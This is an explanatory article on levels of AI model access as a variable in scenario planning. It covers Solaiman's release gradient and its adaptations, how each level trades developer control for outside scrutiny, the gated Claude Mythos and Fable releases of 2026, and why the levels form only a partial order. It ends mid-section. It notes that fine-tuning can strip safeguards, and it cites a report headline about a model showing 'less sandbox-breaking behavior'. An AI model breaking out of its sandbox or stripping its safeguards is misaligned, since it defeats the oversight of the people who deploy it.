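# Levels of AI model access as a variable in scenarios of the future

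## Model release and scenario variables: the basic terms

Model access is the degree to which people outside the organisation that built an AI model can use, study, change or copy it. Developers decide this for each model, and their options range from keeping it secret to publishing everything needed to rebuild it. Long-term planners consider how widely available strong AI will be, because that affects who profits from it and who can misuse it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses "Distribution and model access" as one of six factors behind its five scenarios for British policymakers.

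That phrase joins two vocabularies. Machine-learning researchers speak of releasing a model and its components. Planners speak of scenarios, uncertainties and states.

### What a generative model consists of

A generative model produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to an input. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers adjusted during training that hold what the model has learned. Some large models have hundreds of billions of them. To produce an output, the weights need code that loads them and carries out the arithmetic on the input. Separate training code produced the weights by processing the training data. Documentation records how the developer gathered that data, how the training went and how the model performed in tests.

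The remaining piece is the serving system, the computers and software that run the model, receive requests and return answers. It usually includes a user interface, and sometimes content filters between the interface and the model. Someone typing into a chat window is using all of these parts together. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filters can skew a user's impression of how the model itself performs.

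A developer can publish some of these pieces and withhold others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what a developer might release into three groups by each piece's most straightforward use. The first group is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query, adapt or otherwise examine it. The second group, for risk analysis, contains the training data, the data for later adjustments, an account of how the developer chose and collected both, evaluation results, and information about the workers whose ratings shaped the model's behaviour. The third group, for replication, contains components such as a technical paper on the training process, the training code, configuration settings, and the measurements the developer logged during training.

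The groups overlap, as Solaiman concedes. Training data is grouped with the components for risk analysis, but nobody can replicate the same model without it, and an outsider who has the replication components can also search them for biases. A developer who withholds a dataset for privacy reasons therefore blocks replication too. The three groups include no separate category for the serving system, even though it affects what an outsider can do with a published component.

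### Querying, fine-tuning and self-hosting

Querying a model means sending it an input and receiving an output. A person can do this through the developer's website, and a program can do it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. Either way, the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can log what users ask, limit how often they ask it and cut off those who break the rules. The provider can also swap the underlying model without notice, which causes problems for anyone whose product or experiment depends on a particular version.

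Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller body of data to adapt its weights to a task or style. Some providers let customers do this through an API, where they supply data and then query the altered model without ever holding its weights. People who have downloaded the weights can fine-tune without anyone's permission if they have the skill and hardware. Techniques that adjust only a small set of numbers have made this easier. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safety measures. Solaiman and colleagues note that this can happen even on a closed model with a fine-tuning service, and even when the user means no harm.

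Self-hosting means running a model oneself, which Solaiman and colleagues use to cover both one's own hardware (local hosting) and rented cloud machines. Under managed hosting, another organisation runs the infrastructure. Self-hosting requires a copy of the weights, but it gives users privacy, a version that changes only with their permission, and freedom to adapt the model. The developer can no longer see what users do with the model, at least when it runs on their own hardware.

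Anyone can download a model whose weights are public, but running it can require expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues worked out, as of early 2025, what it took to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters whose weights Meta had published. In a compressed form that uses 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each. At its original 16-bit precision it needs eleven, or twelve to handle the longest input it accepts, which brings the cost of the processors alone to about $300,000. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model that imitates one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's larger systems runs on a personal computer. Hardware prices fluctuate heavily, and renting machines avoids the upfront cost.

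For this reason, Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on money, technical skill and the usefulness of what the user gets.

### Scenarios, critical uncertainties and states

*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen's paper on Norwegian defence planning, defines a scenario as a description of a possible future state or condition within a subject field. A scenario set is a handful of these descriptions that planners use together to test a policy. They ask how the policy would fare in each future and look for where it would fail.

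Forecasts serve a different purpose from scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials, describes most forecasting models as projections of historical trends that rest on a fixed view of how the whole system operates. Analysts can vary an assumption, such as economic growth, to get high, medium and low results, but the projection becomes less reliable as the system changes. The manual instead depicts possible futures as a cone that widens with distance from the present. The line through its middle is what happens if current trends continue, and scenarios are points elsewhere in the cone. A scenario has to be possible and instructive, and the Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any of its five AI scenarios is.

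Scenarios can still have probabilities. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, calculate a probability for every scenario that their variables can generate, so that risk analysts can use the results. This differs from a forecast because it covers the whole range of futures, including the improbable ones with grave consequences.

No set of scenarios can vary everything, so its makers first choose the factors that will distinguish one future from another. These factors, called critical uncertainties, must be both very important and hard to predict. A case from the oil company Shell, which Johansen recounts, shows why importance isn't enough. By 1972 Shell's analysts had concluded that demand for oil was outrunning supply by so much that only ten years of low economic growth could close the gap. Few things mattered more to Shell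 than the oil price, but the analysts considered its rise settled, so they dropped stable, low prices from their scenarios. Similarly, AI in 2030 is more capable than today's in all five scenarios in the British set, and the critical uncertainty is how much more capable it is.

Each critical uncertainty becomes a variable, and the values that the variable can take are its states. Johansen calls these "parameters" and "values", while the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls them "descriptors" and "states". Roponen and Salo formally define a scenario as a list (*s*₁, …, *s*_N) that picks one state for each of N variables. If variable *i* has *n*ᵢ states, the number of possible scenarios is the product *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*_N. In their example, the electricity supply of an invented island in 2060, nuclear output has three states, renewable output four and storage capacity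 three, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 scenarios. The number grows fast as variables are added, and eleven variables with three states each give 177,147 scenarios.

The definition works only if the states of each variable are mutually exclusive (no two can hold at once) and jointly exhaustive (one of them must hold). On the invented island, nuclear output is below 1 terawatt-hour a year with probability 0.5, between 1 and 5 with probability 0.3, and above 5 with probability 0.2. These probabilities add up to 1. If the analysts had left out the lowest state, the scheme would have missed futures with a combined probability of 0.5.

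Overlap between states causes other problems. Roponen and Salo sort global warming over this century into low (under 3 °C), medium (3 to 5 °C) and high (over 5 °C). If "medium" started at 2 °C instead, a rise of 2.5 °C would be both low and medium. Its probability would then count twice. Two careful analysts could also classify the same future differently, even if nobody assigned probabilities.

Both conditions are easy to meet for numerical variables, because a range can always be divided into bands, but harder to meet for qualitative ones. Johansen asks for as little overlap as possible, ideally none. He makes the list of states complete for one of his variables, the means available to an attacker, by adding a last state called "other means". This leftover category is a little inelegant, but analysts can split it later if something important turns up inside it.

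The rule applies to the states of a single variable at a single date, so the Government Office for Science does not break it by describing its AI scenarios as "not mutually exclusive". Those scenarios are long narratives chosen for contrast, and the real future may well combine elements of several or move from one to another. Scenarios that overlap in this way can still be built from variables that follow the rule.

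### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

Johansen's two conditions hold whether or not the states have an order. Whether they do determines what an analyst may do with the numbers often assigned to them. The usual classification of measurement scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) treats measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and distinguishes scales by how freely the numerals can be changed without losing information.

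| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers convey | Harmless renumbering | Permitted summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different | Any, so long as different things keep different numbers | Counts; the most common class |
| Ordinal | Quality grades of leather | Also which is higher | Any that preserves the order | Also the median and percentiles |
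| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Also which differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Also the mean and standard deviation |

Stevens adds a fourth type, the ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length is an example.

The mean first appears in the interval row because, when numbers show only order, the choice of numbers can change which group has the higher mean. Suppose a tannery grades hides from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One batch of three hides has the grades 1, 2 and 5, and another has 1, 3 and 3. The first batch has the higher mean, 2.67 against 2.33. But the grades show only which hide is better, not by how much, so the tannery could equally have numbered the five grades 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The first batch would then be 1, 2 and 10, and the second 1, 8 and 8. The second batch would now have the higher mean, 5.67 against 4.33, though the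 hides are the same. The second batch has the higher median under both numberings.

Temperatures do not have this problem. The mean of 10 °C and 20 °C is 15 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 50 and 68, and their mean is 59, which equals 15 °C. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that two representations such as inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so Stevens wanted only statistics that still hold after converting from one to the other.

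Stevens granted that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and he thought that outlawing the practice would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have objected to the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software revived it without answering the old criticisms or considering decades of work in data analysis. That is a reasonable complaint against using a typology to restrict which calculations a program will run, but it does not refute the leather example. Someone who averages scores from 1 to 5 on a scenario variable needs a reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Without one, the comparison of averages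 may be an artefact of the numbering.

### A label for one model and a state of the world

Solaiman arranges model release methods on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Each level describes a single system at a particular moment, so the gradient is not a ready-made scenario variable, even though its levels are already in order. Solaiman places systems on the gradient by the method of their original release. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, is therefore classed as a staged release, although by 2023 anyone could download it. The image generator Stable Diffusion was first available through a hosted service, and its weights leaked 12 days later.

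A scenario for 2030 has to describe a world with many models. Some will be secret, some will be available through an API and some will be free to download, so "API access" and "downloadable" will both be true of that world. This breaks the first rule for a variable, that its states must be mutually exclusive. The labels also don't show whether the downloadable models are nearly as capable as the secret ones, or who can afford to run them. To use the gradient in a set of scenarios, scenario writers have to redefine its levels, which describe one model's release, to describe a whole world in a given year, so that exactly one level fits.

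## The levels of access, from fully closed to fully open

Scenario writers need to know exactly what each level of access means for a single model before they can redefine the levels for a whole world. A release gradient is a typology that arranges ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open. Each step of the gradient, as applied to one model, is an access level. Several later gradients adapt the one that Solaiman published in 2023, and researchers still use its categories. For instance, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "closed" and "open-weight" models by matching them to two of Solaiman's levels.

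### Solaiman's gradient of 2023

The gradient has six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer's organisation can reach any part of the system, and sometimes only one team inside it can.
- Gradual or staged release: the developer widens access step by step over a planned period, and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms.
- Hosted access: the model runs on the developer's servers, and people use it through a simple interface such as a web page.
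- Cloud-based or API access: the model stays on the servers, but other people's software can call it.
- Downloadable: users can take a copy of the model, while the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
- Fully open: anyone can download every component, with at least basic documentation.

Solaiman derived these levels from generative AI systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, so they reflect the options developers had chosen by then. Solaiman describes the framework as leaving out much of the detail of any particular release. The closed end is the least well documented because the material could not include systems that companies never mentioned.

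In the same period, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. Limited and closed releases became more common after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and the number of closed systems rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind most often closed their systems completely, while OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it. The most prominent fully open releases came from groups founded on the principle of openness, such as the EleutherAI collective and BigScience, a research community of more than 1,000 people. Because access level varied with model size and type of developer, it is hard to isolate the effects of openness using these systems.

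Solaiman mainly argues that a developer who moves along the gradient toward openness gives up control of risk in exchange for outside scrutiny. A developer who offers a model only through a web page shows people just its outputs, but can block requests and close accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, researchers can run experiments that no web page allows, but the developer can no longer make anyone keep a content filter on. Solaiman also gives a political reason for openness. If only a few wealthy companies can examine and adapt powerful systems, the companies' interests determine how those systems develop.

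Solaiman supports the argument with mechanisms and cases, not measurements of scrutiny or control. Publishing a component does not mean that anyone will examine it. Solaiman points out that the datasets behind large models are difficult to analyse and that few tools exist for the task. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that some kinds of research need only the weights, while others need the training data. Restricting access also has limits as a means of control, since outsiders can still attack a model that they can only query.

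The direction of the trade-off has nevertheless held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, finds that publishing a model's weights lets more people test it for flaws but also makes its safeguards much easier for users to remove.

### Fine-tuning as a separate level

Solaiman mentions fine-tuning only as an extra function that a provider can add to an API. Later in 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, made fine-tuning a separate level.

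They made two other changes to Solaiman's gradient. They dropped staged release, which is a schedule for moving between the other levels, and split the fully open level in two according to whether the licence restricts what people may do with the model. With the level they added for fine-tuning, this turns Solaiman's six levels into seven.

Levels of access need to account for fine-tuning as well as querying. In 2023, OpenAI let customers query GPT-4 through an API, but let them both query and fine-tune the older GPT-3.5. Solaiman's gradient puts the two models at the same level, even though customers could adapt only GPT-3.5.

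The *International AI Safety Report* adopted this version of the gradient in its 2025 edition and kept it in 2026. The fine-tuning level stayed the same, but its example changed from GPT-3.5 in the brief to GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-5 in 2026. The 2026 edition notes that people often call the first four levels, up to and including fine-tuning, "closed". Bommasani and colleagues draw the line in the same place, calling a model open once its weights are widely available.

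The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also adapted Solaiman's gradient in *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023). Its version also has seven levels, but different ones. To study how access affects the risk of harm, the Institute added a level for models known only from a technical paper and another for research interfaces that show more of how a model works. It also separated downloads that require registration from those that do not. Its version has no level for fine-tuning, and the Institute concedes that any such gradient is "necessarily reductive".

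The right number of levels depends on what the analyst wants to distinguish. For most purposes, the version by Bommasani and colleagues is enough with its two fully open levels merged, which leaves six. Those two levels differ in their licences, which change what users may lawfully do with a model but not which files they have.

### Fully closed models

Outsiders receive nothing from a fully closed model except, at most, a description whose contents the developer chooses. Solaiman notes that companies announcing image generators sometimes showed only animals or human silhouettes, from which outsiders can learn little about how the system depicts different groups of people. The public may also encounter a closed model inside a commercial product, but cannot examine it separately.

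A technical paper can reveal more. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that such papers mostly help people of intermediate ability, who can apply the method but could not have discovered it themselves. Precise training settings or code for cleaning the data can save them a lot of work.

The developer keeps every form of control. It can log all use, retrain the model or delete it without anyone outside noticing. Theft or a leak could end this control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

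Models at this level are hard to name. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions one in passing, a research version of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had 1,000 copies of its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, work as a team to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. They took 30 hours, whereas the earlier research version had needed 11 days. The research version seems never to have gone on sale, so outsiders know of it from what it did rather than from using it.

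### Hosted access

Hosted access takes no technical skill, so a hosted model can reach many more people than one that requires programming. A large and varied public is good at finding flaws. Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demonstration and withdrew it within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. Solaiman cites the case as evidence that testing by many people is useful, but it also shows how quickly a developer can end hosted access.

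Users can generally do only what the interface allows, and they cannot check which filters or hidden instructions stand between them and the model. Some providers publish additional information about their models, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that in practice this does not generally solve the problems closed models create for scientists who want to draw reliable conclusions from them.

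Besides logging use and replacing the model, the developer can filter requests and answers and give fixed replies to sensitive questions.

Few important models have only hosted access, since companies usually sell the same model through a website and an API. But one model can be at different levels for different customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to organisations it had vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), other business customers can use the model only through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed. Those customers have hosted access to Mythos 5.2, because they get its findings about their code but cannot use the model for anything else.

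### API access

With API access, a company can build a product on the model, and a researcher can send it thousands of test questions and compare the results statistically. Some APIs also return the scores the model gave to possible next words, which reveal more than the finished text does.

Outsiders can sometimes work out what a developer has withheld. OpenAI did not disclose which sizes of GPT-3 it was serving through its API, but people could infer them from the models' performance using EleutherAI's testing software. Solaiman therefore considers an API more useful for research than a website, even though neither gives access to the weights.

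The developer keeps the controls it has under hosted access. Rate limits matter more here, because a program can send requests far faster than a person can type them. Commonly, each user has an allowance of requests that refills over time, and the server rejects requests when the allowance runs out. This hinders attacks that need many queries and protects the servers from overload.

The developer can also move a model back towards the closed end, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, to the public in June 2026 and later withdrew it. Anthropic then announced in its *Newsroom* that the model would return worldwide on 1 July.

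Users keep the answers they have already received, however, and those answers can be used to train another model. This practice, called distillation, passes on some of the original model's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation when it released Fable 5.2, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5.2 is a typical model at this level. It is available through Anthropic's own platforms and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic charges by the token, a short chunk of text. A million tokens cost $8 when the customer sends them to the model and $40 when the model generates them.

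### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access lets customers change a model's behaviour, but the provider keeps the weights, decides which training methods customers can use, and can change those limits later. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) explains that such services may offer only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a model. Someone who holds the weights can use adapters, retrain the whole model, or use any other method.

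Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a safety test of the original model does not show how each customer's version behaves. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has more to supervise than one that only answers queries, but it also has more information. The training examples pass through its systems, so it can inspect them before training starts. It can also log the use of the altered version or delete it.

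The firm that runs the service may not be the one that made the model. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training* claims that such services typically run open-weight models that a hosting company manages for its customers. If so, the hosting company controls only its own service, because a customer it turns away can download the original weights and fine-tune them elsewhere.

If outsiders can't download a model's weights, users who have altered the model lose their altered version when they lose access to the service. GPT-5, the example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a model of this kind that OpenAI released in August 2025.

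### Downloadable weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. The weights alone are not enough to run the model, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* uses a stricter definition. It also requires a full description of the architecture, enough code to run the model on any input, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units the model processes. With these, a researcher can calculate the probability of every possible next token, not just see the one the model picked.

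Users who host the model themselves can adapt it to a language that commercial services neglect, or to a task such as taking medical notes. They can also keep one version indefinitely, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment on the same version years later.

Developers cannot take a model back once they have published its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites that host models and code, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove the files. This stops many casual users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make users install it, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once.

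A licence imposes conditions but does not enforce them. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission. A company of that size is easy to sue, but an anonymous user who breaks a ban on harmful uses is hard even to find, and legal action takes time and money.

Developers therefore have the most influence before they publish. They can give auditors full access first, or remove sensitive material from the training data so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering was ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

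Some developers gate the download of their models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, users often only have to agree to share their username and email address with the developer, though some developers ask for more information or require users to accept specific terms. The developer learns something about who has the model and can refuse further downloads. But anyone who has downloaded the files can send them to others, so Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models, though still a barrier. Gating is stronger for an API because every request has to pass through the gate.

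The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, as examples. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several standard tests when DeepSeek published it in January 2025.

### Fully open models

A fully open model comes with its weights, code, training data and documentation. Besides doing everything the weights alone allow, researchers can trace the model's behaviour back to the texts it learned from. They can check whether test questions were in the training data, and whether particular groups or languages are missing from it. With enough computing power, they can repeat the training, or change one part of it and see what difference that makes.

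The developer has no more control than it would over any other downloadable model, and it has also given up anything it might have withheld from competitors. It can still set conditions in the licence. BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain uses, whereas EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX without such restrictions, so Bommasani and colleagues placed the two models at different levels.

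*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a recent release of this type, a family of models that work with more than text. The developers published the weights and the training and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. They identify the version of every training dataset they used, and all the datasets are public. Users must get third-party data from its original providers, so a complete reconstruction depends on those providers keeping it available. The developers also published two documents prepared for the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI, including a summary of the training content.

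Users have to accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download the Apertus 1.5 models, so the models aren't fully open by Solaiman's definition, which rules out gating. The Institute for Security and Technology puts gated downloads at a separate level, two steps below fully open. It still makes more sense to call the models fully open, because the gate records agreement to a policy and withholds no component from those who agree. Scenario writers who count fully open models should decide in advance how to classify such cases, or their counts will differ.

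### The six levels side by side

| Access level | What the user receives | What the user can do | What the developer can still do | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a description | Read about the model | Monitor, change or delete everything | A research version of Claude |
| Hosted access | Answers in the developer's website or app | Use the functions that the interface offers | Log and filter use, replace the model, close accounts | Claude Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security |
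| API access | Answers delivered to the user's own software | Build products and run large tests | The same as for hosted access | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning access | Answers from a version trained on the user's data | Adapt the model within the provider's limits | The same, and also inspect training examples and delete the altered version | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the weights | Run, study, alter and share the model | Publish corrections; take legal action over breaches of the licence | DeepSeek R1 |
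| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Also trace and repeat the training | The same as for downloadable weights | Apertus 1.5 |

The table applies to cases where the developer also runs the service at the middle levels. It shows what the user can do in principle, whether or not they can afford it. It doesn't establish whether each row is more open than the one above it.

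### Gated releases in 2026

Gated access means only users the provider has approved can use a model, and it can occur at nearly any level. Solaiman treats it as a further choice developers make after choosing hosted, API or downloadable release. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted access to some of their strongest models. Anthropic's announcements describe the terms in the most detail.

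In early April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners besides Anthropic, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. They were all to use the model defensively, to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool.

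The partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or those of three cloud providers. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover use. By June the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

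Partners had API-level access to Mythos Preview. For everyone outside the project, the model was close to fully closed, though the public did get an unusually detailed description of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, and that it had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

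Anthropic changed its approach in June by releasing one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. The public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests.

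Anthropic did not have sole control over who could use Mythos 5. Earlier announcements listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* indicate that the model became unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

The division into two versions continued with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* again describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

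By the next release, on 9 November, organisations could apply for access, security teams through a Cyber Verification Program and researchers through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved users pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as for the more restricted Fable 5.2. They are supervised more closely, since Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. Some customers in the cyber programme who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for now.

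The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as breaking into a system to test it. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests and that a newer model, Opus 5, answers the biology ones. In early tests, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The company says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop in blocks doesn't prove that, because the safeguards could have become either more precise or more lenient.

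For most other work the public loses very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, it publishes results for Mythos but not for Fable. In one test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The cyber programme can also unlock advanced security functions on Opus 5.5. Those functions are restricted, but any customer can use the rest of the model.

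OpenAI had adopted a similar approach by June. That month, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI kept this approach for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began rolling out in September. It said a small group of testers would receive the model's full cyber functions, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and initially restricted access to it.

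## Why the levels do not form a single order

If access levels formed a single order, then of any two releases, one would be at least as open as the other. The gated releases of 2026 are hard to fit into such an order. Security teams vetted by Anthropic can call Claude Mythos 5.2 from their own software, while the general public can't use it at all. Suppose another company offers a model to everyone, but only on a web page. The vetted teams can do more with Mythos 5.2, while everyone else can do more with the web-page model, and the definitions of the levels don't specify which group's access should determine the ranking.

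### Five attributes in one series

The steps along Solaiman's gradient change different things. Going from hosted access to API access changes what users can do with the model, while going from downloadable weights to a fully open model changes which components they receive. Staged release concerns when they receive them. Bommasani and colleagues then split the fully open level according to what the licence allows users to do.

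Solaiman's gradient has no separate step for who gets access, because Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice. A developer who wants to give some access without opening every component therefore decides both whether to admit everyone or only a selected group, and whether to provide access by hosting, API or download. These options make six combinations, but the gradient has only three steps for them. Developers have no choice about whom to admit at the two ends of the gradient, where either no outsiders or all of them have access.

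Even models released to the public are rarely available to everyone. Solaiman and colleagues list age limits and regional restrictions, which providers impose by blocking IP addresses or through terms of use. Regional restrictions can prevent misuse in a region, but they also cut its population off from the benefits. Licences also vary, sometimes within one family of models. Alibaba released the smaller models of its Qwen2 family under permissive licences and larger ones under tailored, more restrictive terms, so the family has no single licence level.

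*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes aspects of a model (its weights, training data or outputs), styles of access (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and access groups (staff, governments, auditors, researchers, the general public). A decision about access specifies which group gets which style of access to which aspect. Restrictions on use count as part of the style. Timing is not one of the three elements, but describing a release at several dates could add it.

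They welcome the "spectrum of access" as a replacement for open versus closed, but warn that it may suggest that usefulness scales linearly with access or follows the same pattern in every domain. The first concern matters only if the levels are treated as more than an ordinal scale. The second is more damaging. Suppose one developer offers an API and publishes the training data, while another publishes the weights and withholds the data. A researcher studying biases in the training texts learns more from the first developer, while one studying the model's internal workings needs the second developer's weights. The two researchers disagree about which release is more open, and both are right for their own purposes.

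### A partial order with seven cases

A partial order is a ranking in which some pairs have no rank relative to each other. For example, any tenant who cares only about price and size will prefer a flat that is both cheaper and larger than another, but if one flat is cheaper and the other is larger, those two facts alone don't determine which one the tenant will prefer.

Formally, write *x* ≤ *y* for "*y* is at least as open as *x*". The relation is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

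- *x* ≤ *x* for every case;
- if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*, then *x* and *y* are the same case;
- if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*.

A single series of levels must be a complete ranking, or total order, which also requires that *x* ≤ *y* or *y* ≤ *x* for every pair.

A small example with two audiences and three powers shows where a single order fails. The audiences are approved users and the public, which includes the approved users. The powers are querying a model, fine-tuning it, and holding its weights. In this example, anyone who can fine-tune a model can also query it, and anyone who holds the weights can do both, given the hardware and skill. Pairing each audience with each power gives six cases, and a seventh is the model that only its developer can use.

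One release is at least as open as another if its audience is at least as wide and that audience can do at least as much with the model. The developer-only case is less open than all the others. Public fine-tuning is more open than fine-tuning for approved users, because more people can do the same thing, and more open than querying for approved users, because more people can do more.

Seven cases make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and the rule ranks 18 of them. Three are left over:

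- querying for the public, against fine-tuning for approved users;
- querying for the public, against weights for approved users;
- fine-tuning for the public, against weights for approved users.

In each of these pairs, one release admits more people and the other lets the people it admits do more.

Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to decide the three pairs somehow. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do so, but three of them contradict the rest of the order. Ranking public querying above weights for approved users, for instance, forces two other decisions. Public querying must then also be above fine-tuning for approved users, which is below weights for approved users. And public fine-tuning, being above public querying, must be above weights for approved users too. Five complete rankings remain. All of them put querying for approved users lowest of the six non-private cases and weights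 for the public highest, and they differ in the middle:

| Ranking | Second lowest | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved fine-tuning | Approved weights | Public querying | Public fine-tuning |
| B | Approved fine-tuning | Public querying | Approved weights | Public fine-tuning |
| C | Approved fine-tuning | Public querying | Public fine-tuning | Approved weights |
| D | Public querying | Approved fine-tuning | Approved weights | Public fine-tuning |
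| E | Public querying | Approved fine-tuning | Public fine-tuning | Approved weights |

Any typology that numbers such cases in sequence adopts one of these rankings, intentionally or not. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology placed gated downloads on their own level above API access, which rules out ranking A. Solaiman's gradient avoids the choice because it does not consider who has access, but it therefore puts Mythos 5.2 on the same step as a model that anyone can call through an API.

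As attributes are added, a larger share of pairs cannot be ranked. Among the six non-private cases, 3 of the 15 pairs (20%) cannot be ranked. If each of the six can also come with or without published training data, there are twelve cases, and 24 of their 66 pairs (36%) cannot be ranked.

### How the purpose decides between rankings

"More open" can mean that the developer has less control, that outsiders can do more research, or that more people can use the model. The order of the unranked pairs depends on which meaning is used. Each cell in this table names the release that counts as more open.

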